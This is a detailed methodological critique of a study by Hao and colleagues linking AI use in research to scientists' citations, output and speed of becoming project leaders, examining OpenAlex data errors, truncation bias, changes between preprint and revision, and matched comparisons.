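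### Methods and datasets that others reuse

Many AI papers come with something other scientists can use, such as a trained model, software or a set of labelled images. Anyone who uses it later has a reason to cite the paper, even if they aren't interested in its original question.

Hao and colleagues have indirect evidence that scientists in different fields reuse methods from AI papers. Papers that cite the same AI paper are 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cite the same non-AI paper, and their subjects spread slightly further from the subject of the paper they cite. You would expect this if a heart specialist and a soil chemist both borrowed an image classifier from the same paper. But it would also happen if many authors mentioned a famous AI paper in passing, so it doesn't prove reuse.

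Hao and colleagues' example of a lasting core citation shows how hard these cases are to separate. Two diabetes-prediction papers from 2020 and 2021 cite a 1988 paper on a learning algorithm called ADAP, which the team presents as the foundation for the newer models. But machine-learning researchers also routinely cite the 1988 paper as the source of a diabetes dataset used for practice and testing. Citing it for the data reflects real influence, but is weak evidence of the algorithm's influence.

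Papers that use AI could also be cited more partly because their results are better. A more accurate prediction of which tumours will spread, for example, deserves more attention. AI papers appear modestly more often in top-quarter journals, which fits this explanation, but the same would happen if editors preferred papers that use AI. None of the three studies measured how accurate or reliable the papers were.

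### Lower scores for disruption

Disruption is a measure of whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. It sorts later papers by what they cite:

D = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The score runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores close to 1 if it makes its predecessors unnecessary, and below 0 if readers always cite it together with them.

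Hao and colleagues found that AI papers score lower on average than other papers, even though they are cited more. They conclude that AI papers mostly develop existing fields and rarely open new ones.

The score also depends on how widely cited a paper's references are, which may lower the scores of AI papers. With *F* at 60, *B* at 30 and *R* at 10, the score is 0.3. If the paper had also used a popular neural network and cited the paper that introduced it, which 10,000 unrelated papers also cite, *R* would rise to 10,010 and the score would drop to 0.003, even with *F* and *B* unchanged. Hao and colleagues don't report a version of the score that leaves out references to general AI methods.

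### What the premium is worth to a career

Hiring and funding committees often look at citation counts, and a high count helps a candidate regardless of why the papers were cited. Papers that use AI gain citations quickly in their first years, so a postdoctoral researcher can show those citations on a job application when a slower paper would still have few.

For most adopters, though, the extra citations to AI papers are probably too few to explain their lead in citations per paper. If AI papers received 98.70% more citations and adopters' other papers were cited as often as anyone else's, AI papers would have to make up about 61% of an adopter's output to produce the 1.6-fold difference. An adopter with one AI paper in a hundred would average about 1% more citations per paper. Unless most adopters use AI in the majority of their papers, their other papers must also be cited more, which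 points to differences between the scientists themselves.

Citations also reflect all kinds of attention. A paper with a flawed model can be cited by critics, by people who reuse its data and by researchers who need a recent AI reference for their introduction. To find out whether AI papers are better science, researchers would have to compare how often results replicate in AI papers and in similar papers that didn't use AI.

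## Leading a project 1.37 years earlier

Hao and colleagues also estimated how long scientists take to lead their first research project, counting the years from a scientist's first paper to their first as last-named author. This takes 7.33 years on average for scientists with at least one AI-augmented paper and 8.70 years for everyone else. The gap is 1.37 years, compared with about four years in the first version of the study. The University of Chicago summary rounds it up to "nearly 1.5 years".

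The 1.37-year figure, like the ratios for papers and citations, compares all adopters with all non-adopters. The study's matched comparison of scientists with similar early careers covers papers and citations but not the time to a first project, so the study has no fairer version of this figure.

### The last author as project leader

In biology and medicine, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the hands-on work, and the last author usually heads the laboratory. Hao and colleagues apply this convention to all six disciplines. They call scientists junior until they publish their first paper as last author, and established from then on.

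The convention would fail if many teams listed their authors alphabetically. In the data, 16.89% of papers have authors in alphabetical order, but much of that is coincidence, since two names fall in order half the time and three names one time in six. To estimate how much, the researchers shuffled each paper's author list ten times and found that 15.31% of the shuffled lists were alphabetical. They took the difference, 1.58%, as the share of papers that use alphabetical order on purpose. That share ranges from 1.05% in materials science to 1.89% in physics.

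The subtraction comes out slightly low, because some deliberately alphabetical lists would also have fallen in order by chance. A small correction raises the estimate:

1.58% ÷ (1 − 0.1531) = 1.87%

Papers that list authors alphabetically are still a small share of the total, but they may involve a larger share of scientists. One paper from a particle-physics collaboration can have thousands of authors, and the last is whoever's surname comes last alphabetically. A physicist who publishes mainly with such a group could run a large part of the experiment and never count as a project leader.

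The shuffling test also can't detect teams that list authors in order of contribution, with the last author contributing least. Zhou and Sun (2024), in *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, used the same measure for biomedical researchers and warned that the last-author convention might not fully apply in other fields. They also noted that some biomedical journals don't put the corresponding author last.

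Contribution statements are better support for using last authorship as a measure of leading a project. Hao and colleagues found that the share of conceptual work, such as conceiving ideas and writing, rises gradually and levels off at 60% or more around a scientist's first last-author paper. Last authors therefore do have a more senior role on average, but the first such paper doesn't mark a sudden change in what a scientist does.

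A last author also need not hold a senior post. A postdoctoral researcher with no laboratory, grant or permanent post can be last author on a short paper with one student. If two people lead a project together, only one can be listed last. Someone who writes a paper alone is its last author by default, since the researchers describe no exception for single-author papers.

### Mistaken identities

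The measure also depends on having the right list of papers for each person. Zhou and Sun looked at 5.8 million researchers in OpenAlex who published in biology or medicine, started after 1999 and had been last author at least once. About 62% of them were last author in the year of their first paper.

Few people start a scientific career as head of a laboratory, so Zhou and Sun suspected that OpenAlex was often matching papers to the wrong person. If it splits a professor's work between two profiles, for example, the second profile may well begin with a last-author paper. They tested this on researchers who became last authors within five years of their first paper. Among those with no affiliation on record, who are harder to identify, more than 80% were last author in their first year, compared with about 60% of the others. The share was 70% among people without an ORCID, an identifier that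 researchers register themselves, and about 40% among those with one.

Hao and colleagues removed the most obvious errors by dropping everyone who started out as a last author. But a split profile can also begin with a paper that lists the professor as a middle author, followed a year or two later by a last-author paper. This looks like a very fast promotion, and it stays in the data. Split profiles contain fewer papers, so they are less likely to include one that uses AI. They would mostly make the non-AI group look faster, which would narrow the measured gap.

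Mistaken identity doesn't seem to be the only problem, since the figure is 40% even among ORCID holders. Some newcomers probably were last authors in their first year, because they wrote alone or with one colleague, or because their team listed authors by contribution.

A scientist's starting date can also be wrong if earlier papers in other fields don't count towards it. Hao and colleagues found their scientists through papers in the six disciplines, and they don't make clear whether they counted any others. If they didn't, a computer scientist who moves into biology after ten years of publishing, and is last author on a biology paper two years later, would appear to have first led a project after two years instead of twelve. Most people like this would be in the AI group, so the error would widen the gap.

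### From yearly rates to average waits

The 7.33 and 8.70 years come from a model, not from averaging the recorded waits. Hao and colleagues used a birth–death model, in which people join and leave a population at random. Here the population is junior scientists, who join it with their first paper and leave it by leading a project or by giving up publishing. If all these events are independent and happen at steady rates, the share of scientists who are still junior after *t* years follows an exponential survival curve:

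S(t) = e^(−λt)

The rate λ (lambda) determines how fast the curve falls. With λ at 0.13, about 88% of scientists are still junior after one year and 27% after ten.

The average wait under this curve is 1/λ. But the researchers counted only waits of more than one year, presumably because they had dropped everyone whose papers all fell within a single year. In this model, the chance of leading a project is the same every year, so a person who has already waited one year still has 1/λ years to go on average. The mean is therefore:

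average wait = 1/λ + 1

| | AI-adopting scientists | Other scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted rate λ | 0.158 | 0.130 |
| Average wait, 1/λ + 1 | 7.33 years | 8.70 years |
| Median wait | 5.4 years | 6.3 years |

With the rounded rate of 0.130, the formula gives 8.69 instead of 8.70. The extra year is the same for both groups, so it doesn't affect the gap. The medians from the same curves differ by about 11 months. The averages differ by more because a minority of scientists have very long waits.

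A constant chance every year isn't realistic, since a second-year graduate student is much less likely to lead a project than someone eight years into a career. The curves still fit the data closely, with an R² of 0.995 for adopters and 0.987 for the others, where 1 is a perfect fit. But a close fit to the sample doesn't show whether the sample fairly represents how long scientists wait to lead a project.

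The researchers fitted one model to scientists who eventually led a project and another to those who left research without leading one. The 1.37-year difference therefore covers only scientists who led a project, which could hide a benefit of AI. If using AI kept some struggling scientists in research until they led a project in their fifteenth year, their long waits would raise the AI users' average.

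### A sample of finished careers

The career analysis covers 2,282,029 people, about half of them in medicine and more than a quarter in biology. Hao and colleagues removed scientists whose papers all appeared within one year and those who began as last authors. They also removed everyone who published after 2022, on the grounds that their careers were still open.

Everyone in the sample had stopped publishing by the end of 2022, because they retired, died, changed jobs or for some other reason. A biologist who started in 2005, led her first project in 2012 and still runs a laboratory would be excluded, even though we know she waited seven years. Hao and colleagues describe the people in the sample as having left academia, but a doctor can stop publishing and still treat patients and teach at a university hospital.

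Some of the scientists counted as having left will also publish again. The data end in March 2025, so a scientist can be counted as having left after little more than two years without publishing. In the supplement, Hao and colleagues report that 23% of the breaks that scientists returned from had lasted more than three years. Adopters were still ahead when the cut-off was moved by a year in either direction.

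Nobody in the sample published in the generative AI era, which starts in 2023 in this study, so the 1.37-year difference can't show whether chatbots help young scientists lead projects sooner. The researchers acknowledge that this era is too short for a separate career analysis.

### Why recent starters look faster

A sample of finished careers makes people who started recently appear to become project leaders sooner. Someone in the sample who published a first paper in 2012 had at most ten years to lead a project. A person who started that year and needs fifteen years can't appear as a project leader, but someone who started in 1982 and needed fifteen can. Statisticians call this truncation because the sample leaves out the longer waits.

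Truncation probably affects AI adopters more than other researchers, because AI use is concentrated in recent years. The share of researchers adopting it rose 362-fold in physics between 1980 and 2025, and at least 135-fold in every other discipline. Adopters therefore probably started their careers later on average, which would make their waits to lead a project look shorter even if AI had no effect.

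An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose everyone becomes a project leader at the same rate, 0.13, whether or not they use AI. If the data cover only the first *T* years of a career, the average wait among the people seen to lead a project is:

1/λ − T ÷ (e^(λT) − 1)

This leaves out the extra year in the study's formula.

| Years covered | Share of scientists seen to lead a project | Their average wait |
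|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 73% | 3.9 years |
| 20 | 93% | 6.1 years |
| 40 | 99% | 7.5 years |

The group with ten years of data seems to lead projects 3.5 years sooner than the group with forty, although both have the same rate. A much milder imbalance would be enough to produce the study's 1.37-year difference. It would appear if all the non-adopters had forty years of data and 39% of the adopters who led a project had only ten.

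Both groups in the study contain a mixture of early and late starters. The study's filter is also stricter than the one in the example, because a recent starter had to lead a project and then stop publishing by the end of 2022. Hao and colleagues don't report when the people in each group began their careers, so the size of the bias is unknown.

The researchers also describe no control for the year in which scientists published their first papers. They fitted separate curves for individual disciplines but not for different starting years. Comparing adopters with non-adopters who started in the same year would give both groups the same amount of time and remove most of the problem.

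Keeping active scientists in the data would also help. Standard survival methods can include those who haven't yet led a project by counting them as junior up to the last date on record. For those who have led one, the time it took is already known.

One of the study's results suggests that truncation may not be severe. Truncation should shorten the time people take to leave science as well as the time they take to lead a project, but Hao and colleagues found that adopters who left without leading a project had stayed about as long as other leavers, or slightly longer. This isn't conclusive, because people who stay longer also have more time to publish an AI paper, which could offset the truncation.

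### AI papers that come after the first project

The study also labels scientists as AI adopters whether they first published with AI before or after becoming leaders. A chemist who first leads a project in year six and co-authors a first AI paper in year twelve counts as an AI adopter who became a leader in six years, even though the AI paper came too late to help.

The promotion may even have led to the AI paper, since lab heads put their names on many projects. Hao and colleagues could have avoided mixing up cause and effect by counting each scientist as a non-adopter until the year of their first AI paper.

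### The chance of ever leading a project

Adopters were also more likely to become project leaders at all. Hao and colleagues put their chance at 45%, which is 13.64% higher than for non-adopters. They chart this result as a ratio, so the increase is relative, and the non-adopters' chance must be about 40%:

45% ÷ 1.1364 = 39.6%

The difference is therefore about five percentage points. Hao and colleagues also report that adopters were less likely to drop out of science, but this is the same finding in another form. Everyone in the sample had stopped publishing, so those who never led a project must have left as junior scientists. If 45% of adopters became leaders, 55% dropped out, compared with about 60% of the others.

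The statistical support is weak. In four of the six disciplines, the researchers report only that P was below 0.2, meaning that a gap this large would appear by chance less than one time in five if the groups had equal chances. The usual threshold is 0.05, or one in twenty. The other two disciplines didn't meet even the 0.2 threshold.

However, the test may make the gap look less certain than it is. In each discipline, it compared 46 yearly values for adopters with 46 for non-adopters, not two million individual careers. If everyone's chance of leading a project rose or fell over the decades, that change would count as noise and could hide a steady difference between the groups. Comparing the groups year by year would be a better test, but the researchers don't report one.

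Counting anyone who ever publishes an AI paper as an adopter should also favour the AI group here. For example, out of 100 junior scientists, 60 might leave after three papers each, while the other 40 become leaders and write 20 each. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, leaders would make up 81% of the AI group and 37% of the other group, even though AI had no effect on their careers.

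The real gap is much smaller than that. One possible reason is truncation, which makes adopters' waits look shorter but could also lower their measured chance of success if many of them started late. People who started recently and had already stopped publishing by 2022 are especially likely to have left before leading a project. Because the two biases have opposite effects, the five-point difference could be too large or too small.

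### Smaller teams with fewer junior members

AI papers have smaller teams mainly because they have fewer junior authors. They average 1.99 junior authors, 31% fewer than the 2.89 on other papers, but only 11% fewer established authors. Teams have grown since 1980 and most AI papers are recent, so the difference might be even larger between papers from the same year.

AI papers may have fewer junior authors because AI does work that junior scientists used to do, such as sorting images of cells. But many AI papers analyse existing data, which never required a large laboratory team. Hao and colleagues can't separate these two explanations because they don't compare similar projects with and without AI. Their definition of a junior scientist may also contribute, because if people who work with AI become last authors sooner, their later papers automatically have fewer junior authors.

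Fewer junior authors per paper doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs for junior scientists, because a laboratory could employ the same people and divide them among more papers.

Smaller teams could also help explain why adopters become last authors sooner. AI papers average 5.57 authors and other papers 6.90, and each paper has one last author. If author order were random, an author would have an 18.0% chance of being last on an AI paper and a 14.5% chance on another paper, a relative difference of 24%. For comparison, adopters in the survival model become leaders at a 22% higher rate than other scientists.

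The two percentages are close partly by coincidence, since adopters also write papers without AI and established scientists are usually the last authors. But the comparison shows that smaller teams alone could produce a gap of roughly this size. Some adopters may become last authors sooner because their papers have fewer senior people on them, without getting their own laboratory any earlier.

Adopters' higher output, by contrast, seems to do little to make them leaders sooner. If they published three times as many papers throughout their careers, and every paper gave them the same chance of being last author, they would become leaders at three times the rate, not 1.22 times. The comparison is loose because the figures cover different samples, but it suggests that many of the extra papers come after adopters first lead a project, or list them in the middle of the author list.

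Hao and colleagues also report that established authors on AI papers are 10.77% younger than those on other papers, measuring age from first publication. This comparison seems to include active scientists, so it should avoid the truncation problem. But younger researchers are more likely to have learned machine learning during their training, so they could be more common on AI papers even if they weren't promoted any faster. The figure also needs checking, because the researchers report the same 10.77% reduction in the number of established authors per paper, and one of the two may be a copying error.

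### Smaller gains for some groups

The gap in dropout rates between AI adopters and non-adopters varies by group. In their supplement, Hao and colleagues compare dropout by gender, ethnicity, region and type of institution. Women were more likely than men to drop out, and the gap between adopters and non-adopters was smaller among women. Black and Hispanic researchers had higher dropout rates than White and Asian or Pacific Islander researchers. AI use was associated with lower dropout among White and Asian or Pacific Islander researchers, but much more weakly among Black researchers.

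Scientists in Africa and South America dropped out more often than those in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region. AI adopters had clearly lower dropout rates than non-adopters in North America and the Asia-Pacific region, but the difference was far smaller in Africa and South America. Dropout rates were lowest at universities and other educational institutions, though adopters had a similar advantage at companies and government agencies.

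These comparisons rest on incomplete data. The researchers inferred gender and ethnicity from names, and their gender analysis covers only 502,336 people, or 22% of the career sample. The ethnicity analysis covers 63% and the regional one 94%. They don't explain why they could assign a gender to so few people. Many authors probably publish under initials or have names that the method can't classify. If the method works better for names from some countries than others, the gender result may mostly describe those countries.

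Errors in matching papers to people could affect the gender comparison too. Zhou and Sun found signs that OpenAlex made slightly more of these errors for women than for men before about 2008, though not afterwards. They didn't establish why, but surname changes are one possibility. If OpenAlex splits a woman's work into two profiles when she changes her name, the first profile looks like a scientist who dropped out. If all her AI papers are in the second profile, the first counts as a dropout who never used AI.

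Hao and colleagues call these findings preliminary and report no test of whether the advantage differs between groups. Gao and Wang found that disciplines with higher proportions of women or Black scientists benefited less from AI, but this doesn't show whether women or Black scientists gain less than colleagues in the same discipline. Differences in money and contacts could explain why some groups gain less. For example, a scientist with little computing power and no machine-learning colleagues nearby may co-author one AI paper with a distant collaborator and count as an adopter without gaining much from it.

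## How the figures changed with the data and the sample

Hao and colleagues first posted the study in December 2024 as a preprint, a manuscript shared before peer review. In October 2025 they replaced it with a revision. The headline figures, published in *Nature*, come from that revision. Both versions cover the same six disciplines, but their figures are very different.

| | December 2024 | October 2025 |
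|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
| Papers flagged as AI | 1,068,694 | 310,957 |
| Share of papers flagged | 1.57% | 0.75% |
| Adopters' papers per year | 67.37% more | 3.02 times as many |
| Adopters' citations per year | 3.16 times as many | 4.84 times as many |
| Average wait to lead a project, adopters | 6.84 years | 7.33 years |
| Average wait to lead a project, others | 10.90 years | 8.70 years |
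| Adopters' advantage in ever leading a project | 32.01% | 13.64% |

Adopters are ahead on every measure in both versions, but the size of the gaps changed. Their lead in papers tripled, from 67% to 202%, while their head start in leading a project shrank by two-thirds, from 4.06 years to 1.37. Hao and colleagues don't mention the earlier figures in the revision or explain why they changed, so readers have to infer the likely causes from the data and methods.

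The main apparent source of the citation gap also changed, from more citations per paper in the preprint to more papers in the revision. In the preprint, adopters received about 1.89 times as many citations per paper as non-adopters (3.16 ÷ 1.67), and publishing more accounted for about 45% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. In the revision, they received 1.60 times as many per paper, and publishing more accounted for 70%.

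### A smaller and different set of papers

Most of the drop in papers happened before Hao and colleagues selected their six disciplines. The starting pool shrank from 109.8 million papers in the preprint to 66.1 million in the revision, and the six disciplines made up 62% of it in both versions.

The preprint's main text doesn't mention the revision's filters for language and for incomplete titles and abstracts. If the English filter was new, it could explain much of the loss, because OpenAlex labels about a quarter of its works as non-English. However, Céspedes et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex*, checked 6,836 articles by hand and found that the database overestimates the share of works in English, so some papers in other languages probably passed the filter.

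OpenAlex also removed the abstracts of Springer Nature's paywalled articles in 2022. In *More open abstracts?*, Kramer (2024) reported that OpenAlex removed Elsevier's in November 2024, apparently at the publisher's request, and estimated that up to 11.5 million articles would lose their abstracts. The revision uses data from March 2025, after the Elsevier removal, while the preprint probably uses data from before it. If so, that removal, which Hao and colleagues don't mention, could explain up to about a quarter of the missing papers.

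Losing one publisher's paywalled articles affects some scientists much more than others. A materials scientist who publishes mainly in Elsevier's subscription journals could lose most of their record, including the single AI paper for which they were counted as an adopter, while a colleague who always publishes open access would lose nothing.

The remaining papers also have larger teams. The average rose from 6.45 authors in the preprint to 6.90 in the revision for papers without AI, and from 4.95 to 5.57 for AI papers. A few extra months of recent papers can't explain much of that increase, so the two versions probably cover somewhat different kinds of research.

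Even when OpenAlex has an abstract, the text may be useless. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, used a language model to check 10,000 English-language journal abstracts, after testing it against human judgments. The model rejected 12% of them. Some contained only the conclusion of the real abstract, while others contained a cookie banner or a website's navigation menu. The rejection rate was 20.5% for papers published before 2000 and 6.5% for those published since 2020.

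A filter that only looks for empty abstracts would miss all of these. Hao and colleagues don't define "incomplete", so we don't know how many they removed. A strict filter would have removed old papers more often than recent ones, while a loose one would have left the classifier with little more than a title for many old papers.

### Half the rate of AI papers

The revision's smaller set of papers explains only part of the drop in AI papers. At the preprint's rate of 1.57%, the revision's 41.3 million papers would include about 650,000 AI papers, but the revised classifier flagged fewer than half that many. Either the revised classifier is stricter, or the papers that dropped out were unusually likely to be flagged.

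Hao and colleagues describe the same two-stage training in both versions. But they took the training papers from OpenAlex, so a change in the database can also change what the classifier learns.

The preprint's classifier had an F1 score of 0.876 on 1,200 papers, and the revised one scored 0.875 on 1,320. Because F1 depends on the mix of papers tested, these scores alone don't show which classifier is more accurate.

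The lower rate of flags doesn't easily explain why the gap in papers grew. In the invented population from earlier, where AI has no effect, raising the rate from 0.75% to 1.57% increases the ratio from 3.2 to 3.4. By that logic, the gap should have been slightly larger in the preprint than in the revision, but it was much smaller.

### Which authors count, and as whom

A change in which scientists were compared could explain more. The paper ratio depends on which authors Hao and colleagues include and how accurately OpenAlex assigns papers to author profiles.

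Between the two versions, Priem (2024) told OpenAlex users in *recent bugs in name disambiguation* that new links to ORCID had introduced errors into author profiles. An ORCID record shows that a person wrote a paper, but not which name in the author list is theirs, so the software sometimes picked the wrong co-author. Priem called the errors relatively rare but warned that they spread, because assigning a paper to one author can mean taking it away from another. The OpenAlex team planned a fix for January 2025, two months before the date of the revision's data.

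We don't know how much the fix changed the study's ratios, but an earlier change to OpenAlex gives a sense of scale. According to Leiden Madtrics' *An update on the Scholars on Twitter dataset*, a new matching system in 2023 cut the number of authors in OpenAlex from 127 million to 92 million. If the papers stayed the same, that alone would raise average papers per author by 38%. Both versions of the study probably use data from after 2023, so this change can't explain the difference between them.

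A single profile could also distort the averages. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* describes a shared "NULL author" ID for missing or unusable names. Unless it is removed, a study that tracks scientists by ID will count it as one person with an enormous output, almost certainly including some AI papers. Hao and colleagues don't mention removing it.

The gap in project leadership shrank between the versions mainly because the estimate changed for scientists without AI papers, whom the study counts as never having used AI. Their average wait to lead a project fell by 2.2 years, which accounts for about four-fifths of the change in the gap. Adopters' average wait rose by about half a year.

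Missing papers are one possible reason. A chemist might have published a first paper in 1988, a second in 1991 and a first paper as last author in 1998. If the 1988 paper drops out because it has no usable abstract, the measured wait falls from ten years to seven. This would affect non-adopters more, since they probably started earlier on average and older papers more often lack usable abstracts. But if the 1998 paper dropped out instead, the measured wait would get longer, so the overall effect could be in either direction.

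The chance of ever leading a project fell from 50% to 45% for AI adopters but rose from about 38% to 40% for other scientists. The sample also shrank, from 3.5 million careers to 2.3 million. A different mix of careers could have affected both the waits and the chances, but the published figures don't show how the mix changed.

### Scientists who publish every year

Hao and colleagues also tested the revised figures on narrower samples of people who had published for at least five or ten years in a row. These samples leave out occasional authors, who pull down the non-AI average.

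| Scientists compared | Papers per year | Citations per year | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, main comparison | 1.67 | 3.16 | 1.89 |
| Revision, main comparison | 3.02 | 4.84 | 1.60 |
| Revision, at least 5 years in a row | 2.40 | 3.88 | 1.62 |
| Revision, at least 10 years in a row | 2.41 | 4.31 | 1.79 |

All the numbers are ratios of adopters to other scientists. The last column, citations per paper, is the citation ratio divided by the paper ratio. The paper ratio varies much more than the ratio for citations per paper, as you would expect if the samples differ mainly in how many occasional authors they include.

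This check seems to use a different group of scientists from the one behind the 3.02 figure. Hao and colleagues describe the 1,495,265 scientists with five consecutive years as 52.30% of all researchers in their dataset, but they would be only 28% of the 5.4 million in the main comparison. The 52.30% figure and the 18.39% given for the ten-year group both match a total of 2,858,901, which is the size of one of the study's samples of finished careers. The check therefore appears to exclude scientists who are still publishing, which may partly explain why the ratio fell from 3.02 to 2.40.

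Requiring scientists to have published for ten years in a row instead of five doesn't reduce the paper ratio any further. The rule sets a minimum output but no maximum, so the most prolific scientists are still the most likely to be in the AI group.

### Other databases, cut-offs and years

Hao and colleagues also checked their results using Web of Science, a commercial database that is more selective than OpenAlex. They could link 23.6 million of their papers (57%) to it. Within this subset, AI papers and adopters still received more citations, and adopters still led projects sooner, so obscure journals are unlikely to explain the gaps. But this isn't an independent replication, because the subset still comes from OpenAlex, and any errors in OpenAlex's author profiles would carry over.

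In the main analysis, a scientist counts as having left science after three years without a paper. A two-year cut-off gives a sample of 2,858,901 careers, and a four-year cut-off gives 1,947,315. In both samples, adopters were more likely to lead a project and did so sooner, so the exact cut-off doesn't create the advantage. But all three samples contain only finished careers, so truncation could affect each of them.

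The study also repeated the citation analysis using only papers from the generative AI era. Among the 2.9 million researchers covered, AI adopters again received more citations. Limiting the period keeps older papers from adding to anyone's total and makes differences in career length matter less, but it leaves too short a period for the career analysis.

These years also include only the beginning of research with generative AI. Hao and colleagues found that the share of AI papers kept growing at its earlier pace for a while after ChatGPT's release before speeding up. They attribute the delay to the time needed to adopt a new tool and get the resulting research through peer review.

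Neither the Web of Science charts nor the charts for the generative AI era include papers per year. The paper ratio changed the most between the preprint and the revision, so it most needed these checks.

### Why selection can survive every check

Finding the same gap in several samples makes it less likely that a quirk of one sample produced it. But it doesn't reveal whether AI caused the gap, because the same kinds of people may adopt AI in every sample. The measured ratio combines two things:

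*R* = *E* × *S*

Among scientists with five consecutive years of papers, AI adopters published 2.40 times as many papers as other scientists. This ratio is the effect of AI on adopters' output multiplied by the ratio there would have been without AI. The data are equally consistent with AI raising adopters' output by 20% when they would have published twice as much as other scientists anyway (1.2 × 2), and with AI having no effect and adopters publishing 2.4 times as much without it (1 × 2.4).

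Repeating the comparison with other data or another sample gives a new *R* but does not separate *E* from *S*. Members of rich laboratories may be more likely to adopt AI, and they would probably be ahead in Web of Science journals, among people who publish every year, and in the years since 2023, because money helps in all of these settings. To estimate *S*, researchers need to know how much adopters and non-adopters published before the adopters started using AI.

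## Scientists with similar early careers, with and without AI

Hao and colleagues examined adopters' earlier records once, in a matched comparison in the supplement, to find out whether scientists already heading for success were more likely to take up AI. They compared 11,019 scientists whose first AI-augmented paper came in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never published one but had received similar numbers of citations a year in their first three years. They followed both groups to year ten.

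The groups began to diverge in year three, and by year ten the adopters received 24.45% more citations a year. In a separate comparison, which matched scientists on early papers instead of citations, adopters published 9.61% more papers than non-adopters in year ten. If non-adopters published two papers a year, that difference would amount to about one extra paper every five years.

| | All adopters and all others | Matched scientists in year ten |
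|---|---|---|
| Citations per year | 4.84 times as many | 1.24 times as many |
| Papers per year | 3.02 times as many | 1.10 times as many |
| First project as leader | 1.37 years earlier | Not compared |

The researchers repeated the comparison with 9,837 scientists who adopted AI in their fifth year. They report "the same pattern" but don't give percentages or the number of non-adopters. In the supplement's text, they describe the two groups as having similar records for five years, but in the chart's caption, for only three.

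The study did not compare project leadership between matched scientists, although it could have counted how many people in each group had led a project by year ten.

### Who is in the comparison

The matched adopters are a small and unusual part of the AI group. AI-augmented papers list about 1.7 million author names, counting repeats. If the average adopter appeared three times, there would be nearly 580,000 adopters, and the third-year group would be about 2% of them. Hao and colleagues don't explain what else a scientist needed to qualify, but a ten-year career was probably one condition.

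That condition also limits which kinds of AI the result covers. To complete a tenth year by the end of 2024, a scientist must have started publishing by 2015. Those who adopted AI in their third year therefore did so by 2017, and none of them started with a chatbot.

These adopters are in one respect a better group to study than the whole AI group, because a scientist three years into a career is more likely to have done the analysis in an AI paper than a department head who is listed as an author on all the department's papers.

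The control group is oddly small, with almost six adopters for each non-adopter. Most of the study's 5.4 million researchers never published an AI paper, so it should have been possible to find several close matches for every adopter. The team may have matched the same non-adopter to several adopters, or chosen a group whose average was similar to the adopters' average. Either method can work, but the team doesn't specify in the supplement which one it used, or how close two records had to be to count as "comparable".

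The small control group also makes the result less precise, because citations vary a lot between scientists. If the standard deviation of citations is twice the average, a 95% confidence interval for the 24.45% gap would run from about 13% to 37%, and most of that uncertainty would come from the 1,926 non-adopters. Hao and colleagues draw confidence bands on their charts but don't state the interval for year ten in numbers.

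It is also unclear how the study counted people who stopped publishing before year ten. Suppose 90% of adopters and 82% of non-adopters were still active, and active people in both groups published equally. If those who had stopped counted as zero, adopters would average 9.8% more papers, almost exactly the reported gap. Adopters would still have an advantage, but it would come from staying in research rather than working faster.

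### Why the drop doesn't measure selection

Adopters as a whole have 384% more citations than other scientists, while matched adopters have 24% more. The two comparisons cover different people at different stages of their careers, so subtracting one result from the other doesn't give the share of the gap due to selection.

The headline citation ratio includes scientists with thirty years of papers, while the matched figure of 24.45% describes a single year early in a career. If a trained model keeps attracting citations for two decades, most of its benefit comes after year ten. The right comparison for the 24.45% would be the unmatched gap in year ten between the same 11,019 adopters and everyone who never adopted AI, which Hao and colleagues don't report.

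Matching can also remove part of a real benefit. The matched period includes the adoption year, so if an AI paper brought someone extra citations in year three, the researchers paired that person with a non-adopter who had done equally well without AI. Some selection also remains after matching, which would make the 24.45% figure too large.

Still, the matched figures are a far better guide for a young scientist deciding whether to learn machine learning. Even if AI caused the entire gap, a scientist who adopted it in year three could expect about 10% more papers in year ten, not three times as many.

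### What a three-year record leaves out

Hao and colleagues matched scientists on early citations, which removed any advantage already visible in those citations. For example, if a famous supervisor had helped a student get cited by year three, the student's match had to be equally well cited.

Matching scientists on their number of papers also helps because those with more papers have more chances to be flagged as AI users. This matters much less between two people who have published equally often up to the year of the flag.

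The match on citations doesn't have this protection. Every adopter in it published at least one paper in year three, since that is how they qualified, but a non-adopter with similar citations may have published nothing that year. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, worked out how large this kind of imbalance can be. They were criticising a different study, which dated scientists' adoption of language models from their first flagged preprint, but their formula applies here too. Let μ be a scientist's average number of papers in a period and *p* the chance that any one paper is flagged. If papers arrive at random and the flags mean nothing, the expected number of papers in the period of the first flag is:

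μ × (1 − (1 − p)e^(−μp)) ÷ (1 − e^(−μp))

For an adopter who averages one paper a year, with the study's flag rate of 0.75%, this gives almost exactly two papers in year three, about one more than usual. By year ten, the adopter could have eleven papers instead of ten, which might account for a good part of a 24% gap in citations.

A short publication record is also a poor guide to a scientist's career. Three years in, many scientists have only two or three papers, which have had little time to attract citations. Luck strongly affects their records at that point, and matching scientists on a number that is partly luck creates a separate problem.

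Suppose that adopters would average 20 citations a year in the long run and non-adopters 10, whether or not anyone used AI. Suppose also that early citations, put on the same scale, are half luck, so the best forecast for a scientist is halfway between their early figure and their group's average. Among scientists matched at an early figure of 20, the adopters can be expected to stay at 20, but the non-adopters will fall back to 15 on average, because many of them had an unusually good start. The adopters end up 33% ahead, although the two groups had the same citation figures in the matched years.

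Hao and colleagues don't mention matching scientists on discipline or on the year their careers began either. Ten citations by year three may be a strong start in geology and an ordinary one in a large biomedical field, and the two careers are likely to develop differently afterwards. Ten citations were also harder to get in 1985 than in 2012, so a non-adopter from the 1980s with the same count may have been the more exceptional scientist, which would put the adopters at a disadvantage in the comparison. But more recent adopters reached year ten just as AI was becoming popular, when many new papers could cite their work. The supplement doesn't give the starting years, so we don't know which effect was larger.

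The researchers also didn't match people by institution, supervisor, funding or position in the author list, and their data don't include ambition. Two doctoral students may each have three papers and eight citations, but one has a supervisor who runs a well-funded imaging centre and the other shares a microscope with three other groups. The first student is more likely to work with AI, but would also be more likely to do well without it.

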